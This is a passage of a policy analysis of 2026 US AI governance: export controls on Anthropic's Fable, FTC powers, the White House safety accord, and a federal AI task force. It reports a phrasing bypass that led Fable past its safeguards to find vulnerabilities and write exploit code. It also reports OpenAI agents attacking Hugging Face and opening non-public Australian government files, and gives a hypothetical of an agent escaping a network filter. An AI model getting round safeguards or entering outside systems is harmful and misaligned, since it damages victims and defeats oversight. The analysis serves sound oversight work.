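Officials acted after hearing of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way to phrase requests so that Fable identified software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The government's side comes mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's. Sacks described the bypass as serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that the company had refused, and that the export controls were a last resort. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the decision and told the committee that it was based on the government's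 own evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

Anthropic replied on the day of the letter that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the bypass had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. In its later tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

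On the public evidence, Anthropic's argument about this bypass is the stronger one. If much weaker models could do the same work, Fable gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and its first statement did not mention the exploit code. Officials could also reasonably have feared that one gap in the safeguards meant there were others, since the model behind them was Mythos. That fear would better justify a short precautionary pause than a claim that Fable had become a weapon. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI does not seem to have published its own assessment, although both sides have relied on its work.

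### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls normally apply when someone sends an item abroad or releases technology to a foreigner. A person who types a question into Fable receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on the company's servers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the bureau itself has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and decided in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The military intelligence regulation also covers only users from a defined set of countries, whereas Lutnick's letter covered foreign nationals from every country.

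Commerce could respond that remote access may give away part of the technology, because it makes distillation possible. Rozenshtein adds that a model's explanation of how to carry out a cyberattack might itself count as controlled technology. Controls on the weights would be easier to defend, but they would apply mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees, who might be needed to repair the safeguards. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted existing law covered it.

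No court seems to have settled the question. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government on 23 June, while Anthropic complied and negotiated. Anthropic's choice was probably commercially sensible, because its California suit over the supply chain designation took more than five months to reach a final ruling, whereas Fable was back on the market in less than three weeks.

### The terms on which access returned

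Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. He was less specific in public, writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

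Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but interrupts more harmless programming work. It promised designated agencies earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for their research. It also promised to join the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws. Some of this continued existing cooperation, but the promise on future models gave Commerce a say in releases that EO 14409 had left voluntary. Commerce obtained that promise in a private letter to one company.

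### What the FTC can compel

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The commission does not seem to have published its demands or named a suspected violation, and the companies do not seem to have explained their positions in detail. So far, the inquiry therefore matters for what the law allows the commission to ask for.

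The FTC has two main ways to obtain information. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to answer written questions for a study, even if it does not suspect them of anything. In January 2024 it used this power to ask Anthropic, OpenAI and three large technology companies about their investments and partnerships. If it suspects a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and can cover documents, written answers and testimony under oath. A company can ask the commission to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company still refuses, the commission has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

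The FTC can use these powers to obtain material that a developer might never give to a voluntary tester, such as internal messages about a failed safety test or drafts of a public statement. The law restricts what the commission may publish, especially trade secrets. The FTC also lacks the technical staff of CAISI or the NSA, so it could more easily show that a company had misdescribed a test than judge whether the test was good.

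The FTC's power over the models themselves is weaker. The FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices, so a developer that advertised safeguards it did not have could be liable for deception. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A model that might help a foreign army fits this test poorly. To stop a release quickly, the commission would have to persuade a judge to issue an injunction. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation, but it can negotiate a binding settlement and seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2021 it made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models built with photos that users had not properly agreed to share.

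Congress designed the FTC to be independent of the president, but in February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to coordinate their priorities with the White House. The FTC's chairman also sits on the Super Intelligence Force. Developers may therefore see the inquiry as part of the administration's wider policy, even if FTC staff treat it as ordinary law enforcement.

### Whether the threat of compulsion helps voluntary testing

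Kessler made the case for compulsion when Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward. He answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in EO 14409. On this view, a purely voluntary scheme works least well with the developer that most needs checking, because that developer has the most to lose from a test, and a power that officials rarely use gives it a reason to take part.

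The opposing argument is that companies share problems only when sharing is safe. Suppose a developer discovers a bypass in its own model and estimates a 20% chance that officials will learn of it from someone else. If officials restrict every model with a known bypass, reporting it raises the risk of restriction from 20% to 100%. If they instead give developers who report a flaw time to fix it, and end up restricting only one such model in twenty, reporting lowers the risk from 20% to 5%. The threat of restriction encourages openness only if developers believe that officials will treat a reported flaw more leniently than a hidden one.

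The Fable case could support either belief, depending on whose account is right. If Anthropic refused a reasonable request to fix or withdraw the model, other developers would learn to act promptly when officials contact them. If the company had cooperated before the release and then received a letter with no details, they would learn that cooperation offers little protection. The terms of 30 June do not remove the doubt, because Anthropic must report malicious use of its models and a serious report could be the change of circumstances that brings the controls back.

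Amazon's role also creates conflicting incentives for disclosure. A developer that hides a flaw risks having a partner or rival find it and tell the government, which strengthens the case for reporting first. But outside testers have also seen that one report can take a partner's product off the market, so some may tell only the developer next time. Developers may also become more careful about whom they invite to test.

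The companies' later conduct fits Kessler's argument better. Anthropic offered agencies more access, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 when officials asked, and no developer seems to have publicly withdrawn from testing. But both companies had other reasons to cooperate. OpenAI had called for compulsory testing ten days before Lutnick's letter, and Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous releases. A company that started to share less would also be unlikely to announce it. It might run fewer tests that could produce unwelcome results, or have its lawyers edit the results, and the FTC's power to demand internal records could make it more tempted to do so.

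The dispute with the Pentagon is weaker evidence about testing, because it concerned how the customer could use the product. It does suggest a limit to compulsion, since the designation let the department exclude Anthropic but not obtain Claude on its own terms. The export controls, by contrast, threatened the company's worldwide sales and led to an agreement within weeks. Both measures also fell on a company already in open conflict with the administration, and Hegseth publicly linked them, celebrating the export controls as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic. Other developers may have concluded that the danger lay in quarrelling with officials, in which case they would have learned little about the value of honest testing.

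Clearer rules on when the government will intervene would make the threat easier to tolerate. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic wants Congress to create a transparent process for blocking unsafe models, but Kessler told the same committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

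Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses. It would score each bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, the Fable bypass would score very low on the first measure. Officials would have more reason to trust a score if someone other than the developer worked it out. Commerce has not publicly agreed to use the scale.

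## The September 2026 accord: what companies agreed to do themselves

On 29 September 2026, three months after the Commerce Department ended its dispute over Fable 5 by agreeing private terms with one company, the White House obtained public promises from six companies. The company signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Trump also signed the document and published it on Truth Social. It has one page of text and one of signatures (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

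The signatories differ from the companies that let CAISI test their models. Meta signed the accord but was not among the five developers with testing agreements in May 2026. Microsoft has such an agreement, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting without signing. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, also attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

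### The four layers

The core of the accord is four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. The first layer concerns a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning how far the model behaves as its developer intends.

| Layer | What each company promised | Who does the work | Who receives the results |
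|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Engineers and safety staff | The board committee |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Company employees | The board committee |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent body assess whether the controls work | An outside organisation | The board committee |
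| Board committee | To oversee the other three layers and make sure that problems are fixed | Independent directors | Nobody outside the company |

Each company pays for its own staff and directors, and presumably for the auditor, since the White House later described the companies as hiring one. No agency seems to have a role in any layer. The accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

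The accord does not require developers to report critical incidents, although some states now do. Suppose an AI agent in a training run gets past a network filter and logs in to a hospital's server. The company's monitoring raises an alarm, and engineers stop the run. The internal team finds that the alarm came six hours late and has the engineers fix the delay. The auditor later tests the new alarm and reports to the board committee, which confirms the fix. Under the accord, all of this could happen without anyone telling the hospital, CAISI or the public.

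The accord goes further than the cyber review in EO 14409 in two ways. It covers training, whereas the review begins at most 30 days before a model reaches trusted partners. Covering training matters because AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests and training in the months before the signing. The accord also covers biological and chemical threats, which the order's benchmark does not measure. The accord does not mention nuclear weapons, though its phrase "areas like" could include them.

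The auditor assesses only whether controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company chooses to monitor 10% of its agents' sessions, an auditor can confirm the figure and issue a clean report, although nobody watches the other 90%. The board committee would decide whether 10% is enough, or the companies would settle it in the common standards they promised to work out at regular meetings.

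Some signatories already had bodies resembling the second layer. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI and an AGI Safety Council at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's group recommends safeguards to the company's leaders. Checking afterwards that the safeguards work is a different job, closer to internal audit, so even these companies may have to make changes.

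The accord does not seem to define what makes a board committee independent. Directors usually count as independent if they are not executives and have no significant business with the company. But Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace even directors who meet that test.

### The December milestones

The accord set no dates. On 3 December 2026, members of its follow-up task force met the six companies, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI, and the White House announced a timetable. CNA carries Reuters' account of the White House statement, and *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes more of it.

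| Date | Step | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a "roadmap and timeline" for technical controls | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance with the accord | "Will aim" |

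The board meeting is the only commitment stated as an aim, so a company whose directors have not met by February will not have broken a promise. The White House did not explain why, although a company can normally arrange a board meeting more easily than it can hire an auditor.

The controls have no deadline. The companies only have to announce by the end of December when they will introduce them, so a company could comply with a plan that runs for years. The auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, so its first task may be to comment on a draft. The published accounts do not make clear whether the six companies will share one set of standards or each write its own. If each writes its own, a company could pass its audit by setting a low minimum.

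The White House also described the auditor only as "external", whereas the accord requires an independent one. This may be loose drafting, since the accord still stands, but a company that wants a lenient auditor could exploit the difference.

### The commitments of July 2023

Biden had obtained similar promises in July 2023, when seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reported that eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September. Apple followed in 2024. Of the six signatories of the 2026 accord, only xAI had not made the earlier commitments.

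The companies promised in 2023 to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. They agreed to share information about risks with governments and one another, make it easy for outsiders to report flaws, and publish what their models could and could not do. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, to study risks to society, and to apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change.

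The 2026 accord is stronger on how a company governs itself, because it requires an auditor and a board committee and the earlier commitments did not. It is weaker on openness because it has no equivalent of the earlier promises to publish and to share information with governments, which did the most to let outsiders judge whether companies were keeping their other commitments.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept their commitments, based on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. In July 2024, MIT Technology Review had found that the first seven signatories were doing more testing and more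 work on watermarks but had made little progress on transparency or accountability.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the researchers counted only public evidence and companies have good reason not to describe how they guard their model weights. But outsiders could not confirm that the companies that published no evidence had kept their promises, and they will not be able to confirm compliance with the accord either if the auditors' reports stay inside the companies.

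### What would make an auditor independent

Financial auditing offers a useful comparison. Since 2002, US law has required a committee of independent directors at each listed company to hire, pay and oversee the auditor. The law also bars auditors from selling many other services to the same client, and a separate oversight board inspects audit firms. Auditors check accounts against published rules, so two competent firms should reach similar conclusions.

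AI safety audits have no such rules, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. The article describes the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which wants to help set standards but does not conduct audits. Its founder, former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage, calls for independent audits of the leading developers (Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). AVERI's scale for audits runs from limited to very high assurance, and the higher levels require more access for the auditor.

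The same people may end up writing the rules for auditing and applying them. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three organisations that evaluate AI models, contributed to a paper led by Brundage (2026) on auditing. This overlap is hard to avoid while so few people know how to do the work.

Access alone does not make an auditor independent. In June 2026, before the accord, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, which is more than most outsiders see. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers still cannot tell whether OpenAI asked for changes. A more independent arrangement would let the developer remove trade secrets and details useful to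 attackers, and leave the conclusions to the evaluator.

It also matters who hires and dismisses the auditor. If the managers who built the controls choose the auditor each year, the auditor could lose its contract over a harsh report. A company could let its board committee choose, as with financial auditors, but the accord does not seem to require this. An evaluator that earns much of its income from one developer would have the same problem even if a sympathetic committee chose it.

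Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* sets a stricter standard for independence. It does not count even CAISI as independent, because CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It calls for evaluators from outside the industry who also examine matters such as privacy and the reliability of information. The accord's auditors would fall well short of this standard, since they work for the companies and check a short list of security risks.

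### The auditors named by early December

OpenAI had gone further in public than the other companies. In November 2026 it announced agreements with four outside evaluators and linked them to its promises under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The evaluators may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and may talk to the engineers responsible.

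- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment.

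Apollo and METR come closest to the third layer, because both will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring work. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings, and an organisation that helps repair a model is badly placed to audit the repair. OpenAI was under pressure when it described the four agreements as a first phase, in the same week that California sued it over safety failures.

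It is less clear what the other five had done. Anthropic's safety framework already included commitments to third-party audits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), and SecureBio had reviewed part of one of its risk reports in February. Neither counts as naming an auditor under the accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI may have chosen auditors with little publicity, but the December deadline suggests that at least some signatories still had to hire one.

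### The case for self-policing and the case against

The accord's clearest advantage is speed. Its first deadlines fall 93 days after the signing, whereas the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its reporting rule more than ten months after Biden's order and seems never to have finished it. The companies also know their own systems best. An engineer who runs a training cluster can add an alarm in an afternoon, while an official would first have to learn how the cluster works.

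Supporters disagree about how much the accord settles. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, and his adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

The accord carries no penalty and no court can enforce it, so critics can point out that a company loses nothing definite by breaking its word. The FTC might act against a company that falsely advertised an independent audit, but it would have more trouble with one that quietly hired a weak auditor. That company would also have no duty to publish the report that might reveal the weakness. In July, the Future of Life Institute found that developers' own safety frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack clear authority for decisions. The accord's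 board committee could help clarify that authority if its members are willing to stop a training run.

The companies may try to set the missing standards themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to launch a standards body by early 2027 that would operate without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). A shared standard would make audits comparable, but rivals that agree on how to develop their products risk antitrust claims. Plaintiffs had already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

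The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law over time. Trying them voluntarily first could help Congress by showing which controls work and what an audit costs, but only if someone outside the companies sees the results. It could also give opponents of legislation a reason to delay it. Illinois already requires safety audits, California passed laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors, and a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, includes many of the accord's principles.

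## The Super Intelligence Force: a task force led by the Director of National Intelligence

On 4 October 2026, five days after signing the accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who would follow up on it. The group coordinates federal work on AI, and its members later met the companies to agree the accord's December dates. Trump had first promised such a group in September, in response to calls for more safeguards. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, he said then that officials could look for "BAD" through the existing criminal and civil justice system.

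The Force's name uses "Super Intelligence", the term that Trump made compulsory in EO 14434, as Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* recounts. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, but the Force deals with AI in general.

### Who sits on it

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes him and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as joint heads, but the group's charter reportedly makes Ferguson one of three vice chairs. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Wiles is also a member of the Force.

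*Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* and *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, both from Hindustan Times, give the fullest lists of the task force's members. The second article relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting on the charter.

| Person | Post | Place in the Force | What the post brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chair | Intelligence on foreign governments and other threats |
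| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | Vice chair | An agency that can demand company records |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defense for research and engineering | Vice chair | Military research |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Vice chair | Federal hiring |
| JD Vance | Vice president | Member | Political weight |
| Pete Hegseth | Defense secretary | Member | The armed forces and the NSA |
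| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Member | Financial stability and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse |
| Susie Wiles and Richard Walters | White House chief of staff and a deputy | Members | Authority inside the White House |
| David Sacks | Co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) | Outside participant | Links to the technology industry |
| Condoleezza Rice | Former secretary of state | Outside participant | Experience of foreign policy |

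### Legal basis, money and charter

No published executive order or memorandum seems to establish the Force, so it has only the legal powers that its members already hold. For example, chairing a committee that includes Ferguson does not give Clayton the FTC's power to demand a developer's records. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority the role carried, or whether it included setting safety standards or reviewing advanced models.

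No budget or staff list for the Force seems to be public. An agency can generally use its own appropriations for the expenses of an interagency group in which it has a representative, so the members' departments can lend staff and pay for their share of the work. Biden's White House AI Council lacked a budget, but an executive order set out its members and duties. Congress has even less to inspect for the Force than it had for the council. According to Hindustan Times, Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the Force had no durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation.

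The Force's two outside participants could make it subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The Act requires many groups that advise the president to open their meetings and records to the public, but it exempts those made up wholly of federal officials. In 2005, in a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court ruled that outsiders bring a group of officials under the Act only if they have a vote or a veto. If Sacks and Rice only join the discussion, the Force can probably keep its meetings closed.

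The charter gives the Force 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibility for them. The deadline is 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. The report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The Force will also look at biosecurity and at risks to sectors including finance, energy, transport, agriculture and the water supply.

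Officials told the Wall Street Journal that risks would still be managed mainly through industry. The charter calls for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, which suggests that the Force's proposals will be modest. However, the Force will also consider what Congress might do, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*. The charter allows the government to continue the work beyond 120 days or transfer it to an agency.

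### The first two months

At its first meeting, in October, the Force agreed to address cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports the White House account of the meeting, which includes three plans. PCAST, the president's panel of science advisers, will write a report on these risks. The Force will create ways for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and will set up a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, with the Justice Department and the FTC among its members.

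The members did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting. The report requested from PCAST will give the Force scientific advice that it mostly lacks, but Sacks co-chairs PCAST and also takes part in the Force, so he will help oversee the advice and then help discuss it.

Kupor was more demanding in a television interview on 12 October. He said developers must test their products before release and tell the government when problems arise, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He also said officials would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". He suggested that outside auditors report to company boards and that officials be able to verify the results and enforce the law.

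That would go well beyond the accord, and the schedule that members of the Force agreed with the six companies on 3 December included no government verification.

At the December meeting, officials and companies also repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The White House statement, as reported, did not identify the agency that made this assessment, and banks and software makers that rely on encryption had little other information about the threat.

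### How officials learn of an incident

The Force's most practical task may be its review of how developers report incidents. Two cases from the summer of 2026 show what a reporting system would have to handle. Both involved OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision.

Agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published in August.

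In the other case, nobody seems to have raised an alarm at the time. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal in June. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least a month later. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between 72 and 101 days after the agent opened the files, depending on the date in June.

No federal rule seems to have required OpenAI to tell a US agency about either incident. The charter suggests as much, since it raises the question of whether developers should have a legal duty to notify the government of breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. Existing duties mostly fall on the victims of an attack, not on a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's system. For example, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require covered operators to report a serious attack to CISA within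 72 hours once CISA's rule is in force. Anthropic had promised the Commerce Department in June that it would report malicious activity, but that was a private agreement with one company.

State law is only a partial substitute. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. But the law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it is unclear whether either of these incidents would count. The definition could easily exclude an agent that reads a foreign government's files without hurting anybody.

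Clayton expects mechanisms to develop "in dialogue, just like there are in other industries", and has pointed to risk management at the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which he once led. An SEC rule adopted after he left gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident once they decide it is material (important to investors). If AI developers had a similar deadline, starting when they discovered that an agent had entered an outside system, OpenAI would have had to report the Australian incident by 4 September even if it learned of it as late as 31 August. That is six days earlier than it did report.

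Such a rule would not have shortened the longer delay, which was between the agent's action and OpenAI's discovery of it. To shorten that delay, the government would also need to require developers to check agents' records promptly. Otherwise, a developer that rarely checked them could still meet every reporting deadline. The accord's promise to monitor models may help, but it sets no time limit for finding an intrusion.

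In the Hugging Face case, a notice on 20 July would have come after the victim's own disclosure but could still have been useful. Investigators who know that an attack came from a test in California can stop searching for a foreign intelligence service or a criminal gang and ask the developer which other systems its agents reached. A brief early notice that the developer's agents are probably responsible may therefore be more useful than a complete report a month later.

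The Force has not publicly settled who would receive these warnings. CISA knows how to protect other possible victims, the FBI investigates crimes, and CAISI studies how models behave. If the victim is a foreign government, the State Department has an interest too. Developers should not have to work out which agencies to contact during an incident. One office could take the first report and pass it on, with a deadline for contacting the victim.

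The planned link to law enforcement complicates this. The FTC was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic when Trump made its chairman a vice chair of the Force, so a developer may fear that a warning sent to protect others will become evidence against it. A limited protection would be sensible, such as a rule that prosecutors treat a prompt and honest report as a reason for leniency. The government should not promise immunity for every reported break-in, because a company could then be careless and escape the consequences by confessing. The Force could recommend a leniency rule, but the Justice Department would have to apply it.

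### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department has set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which could write such guidance. A memorandum of 13 October established it, and the department announced it on 5 November. According to National Law Review (2026), its stated purpose is to protect American leadership in AI from misuse by foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies that commit fraud or other unlawful acts.

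The memorandum gives the departmental task force six functions:

- organising criminal and civil enforcement involving AI;
- keeping investigations by different offices from getting in each other's way;
- recommending enforcement priorities;
- acting as the department's main contact with Clayton's Force and, where appropriate, other agencies;
- taking in the work of an earlier AI task force from January 2026 and coordinating the civil lawsuits that the department brings;
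- writing guidance on prosecutions and on how to judge a company's compliance measures, and advising on legislation.

Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss lead the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its members include representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the group would "facilitate our partnership" with Clayton. Unlike the Super Intelligence Force, it belongs to a department that can open investigations and take cases to court.

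The task force can ask offices to notify it before they open an AI case, and again before they seek charges or settle. If a prosecutor in Texas wanted to investigate someone who used a frontier model to hack a hospital, and FBI agents in New York were already following the same suspect, the task force could put the two teams in touch. The memorandum does not seem to require the task force's approval, but National Law Review expects the extra step to slow some investigations. Defence lawyers would also have another office to lobby.

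These notices are internal, so they do not cover incidents that developers keep from the government. The January task force could even reduce reporting from outside the government. Trump called for it in a December 2025 order so that the department could challenge state AI laws in court, and some of those laws contain reporting duties that federal law lacks. If the department defeated those laws before Congress or an agency had created a replacement, officials would hear about fewer incidents, which would undercut the Force's effort to keep them better informed.

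### An intelligence chief as coordinator

Clayton's greatest advantage is his access to secret intelligence. The Director of National Intelligence heads the intelligence community and oversees its main budget (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*, 2026). His agencies may be the first to know if a foreign service steals a model's weights or a terrorist group starts looking for a particular pathogen. Developers cannot find this out for themselves, but Clayton is well placed to press an agency for a version of the intelligence they can use, much as NNSA wrote a list of nuclear indicators that Anthropic's staff could read.

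His career also suits some of the work. He chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and later served as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, so he knows about disclosure, audits and enforcement, which the accord and the incident review both need. But he is a lawyer rather than an AI researcher, and he would have to rely on others to judge whether a test of a model was any good. He had also been intelligence director for only two months when Trump gave him this second job.

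Clayton has less authority outside the intelligence agencies. He cannot give orders to the Commerce Department or the Department of Health and Human Services, and he has no vote on the National Security Council. If a cabinet secretary refuses to lend specialists or share a finding, Clayton has to take the matter to Wiles or Trump. The direct reporting line makes that easier, and Wiles's membership may help him more than any clause in the charter, though this kind of influence can disappear if the president loses interest.

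Secrecy is a larger problem. As of early October, the White House had not released detailed information about the Force, so outsiders knew its charter mainly from press reports. The objection to the unpublished framework under EO 14409 applies here too. A small developer cannot use a warning system without seeing the instructions, and victims of an incident cannot tell whether anyone broke an unpublished rule.

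Incident reports may also contain private conversations between Americans and an AI model. Many people would be uneasy about sending these to an intelligence office, even one that promised to use them only for safety. The Force has civil liberties on its agenda and plans to consult advocates, according to NDTV. Privacy would be better protected if a civilian agency received the reports first and removed personal details before sharing them.

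Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and argued that a lead over adversaries would help the United States deal with the dangers. Kupor also warned that slowing down would not stop other countries. If they are right, promoting American AI and reducing its risks are largely the same job. The two incidents at OpenAI complicate this view because no adversary caused them. OpenAI did not see in time what its own systems were doing, and a lead over China would not have fixed that problem.

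The membership adds to these doubts because it brings in little civilian science. None of the publicly named members runs a biological agency. Hindustan Times names four agencies as partners in preparing recommendations, and the Department of Health and Human Services is not among them. Homeland Security is, but the administration had already cut back its biological work, along with that of Clayton's own office.

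The fullest published list of members ends with "and more", so a health official may be an unnamed member. PCAST will also cover biosecurity in its report, but a panel that writes one report cannot replace a department that can check a new pathogen claim the same week. The Energy and Commerce secretaries are missing from the public lists too, which leaves the nuclear laboratories and CAISI with no named representative. Trump could add both secretaries and the health secretary in another post.

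## Hiring and keeping AI experts in government

The Super Intelligence Force works through its members' departments, so it can draw only on the specialists those departments have hired. One of its vice chairs, Scott Kupor, oversees federal hiring as director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Biden and Trump each launched a programme to recruit technical specialists. In the period between the two programmes, the government lost far more technical staff than either programme recruited.

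### The AI talent surge

In EO 14110, Biden launched a "National AI Talent Surge" and created the AI and Tech Talent Task Force to run it. The White House deputy chief of staff for policy, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and OMB convened the group, which also included OPM and the councils of agencies' data, AI and personnel chiefs. *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), the task force's report to the president, gives the fullest account of the surge's first five months.

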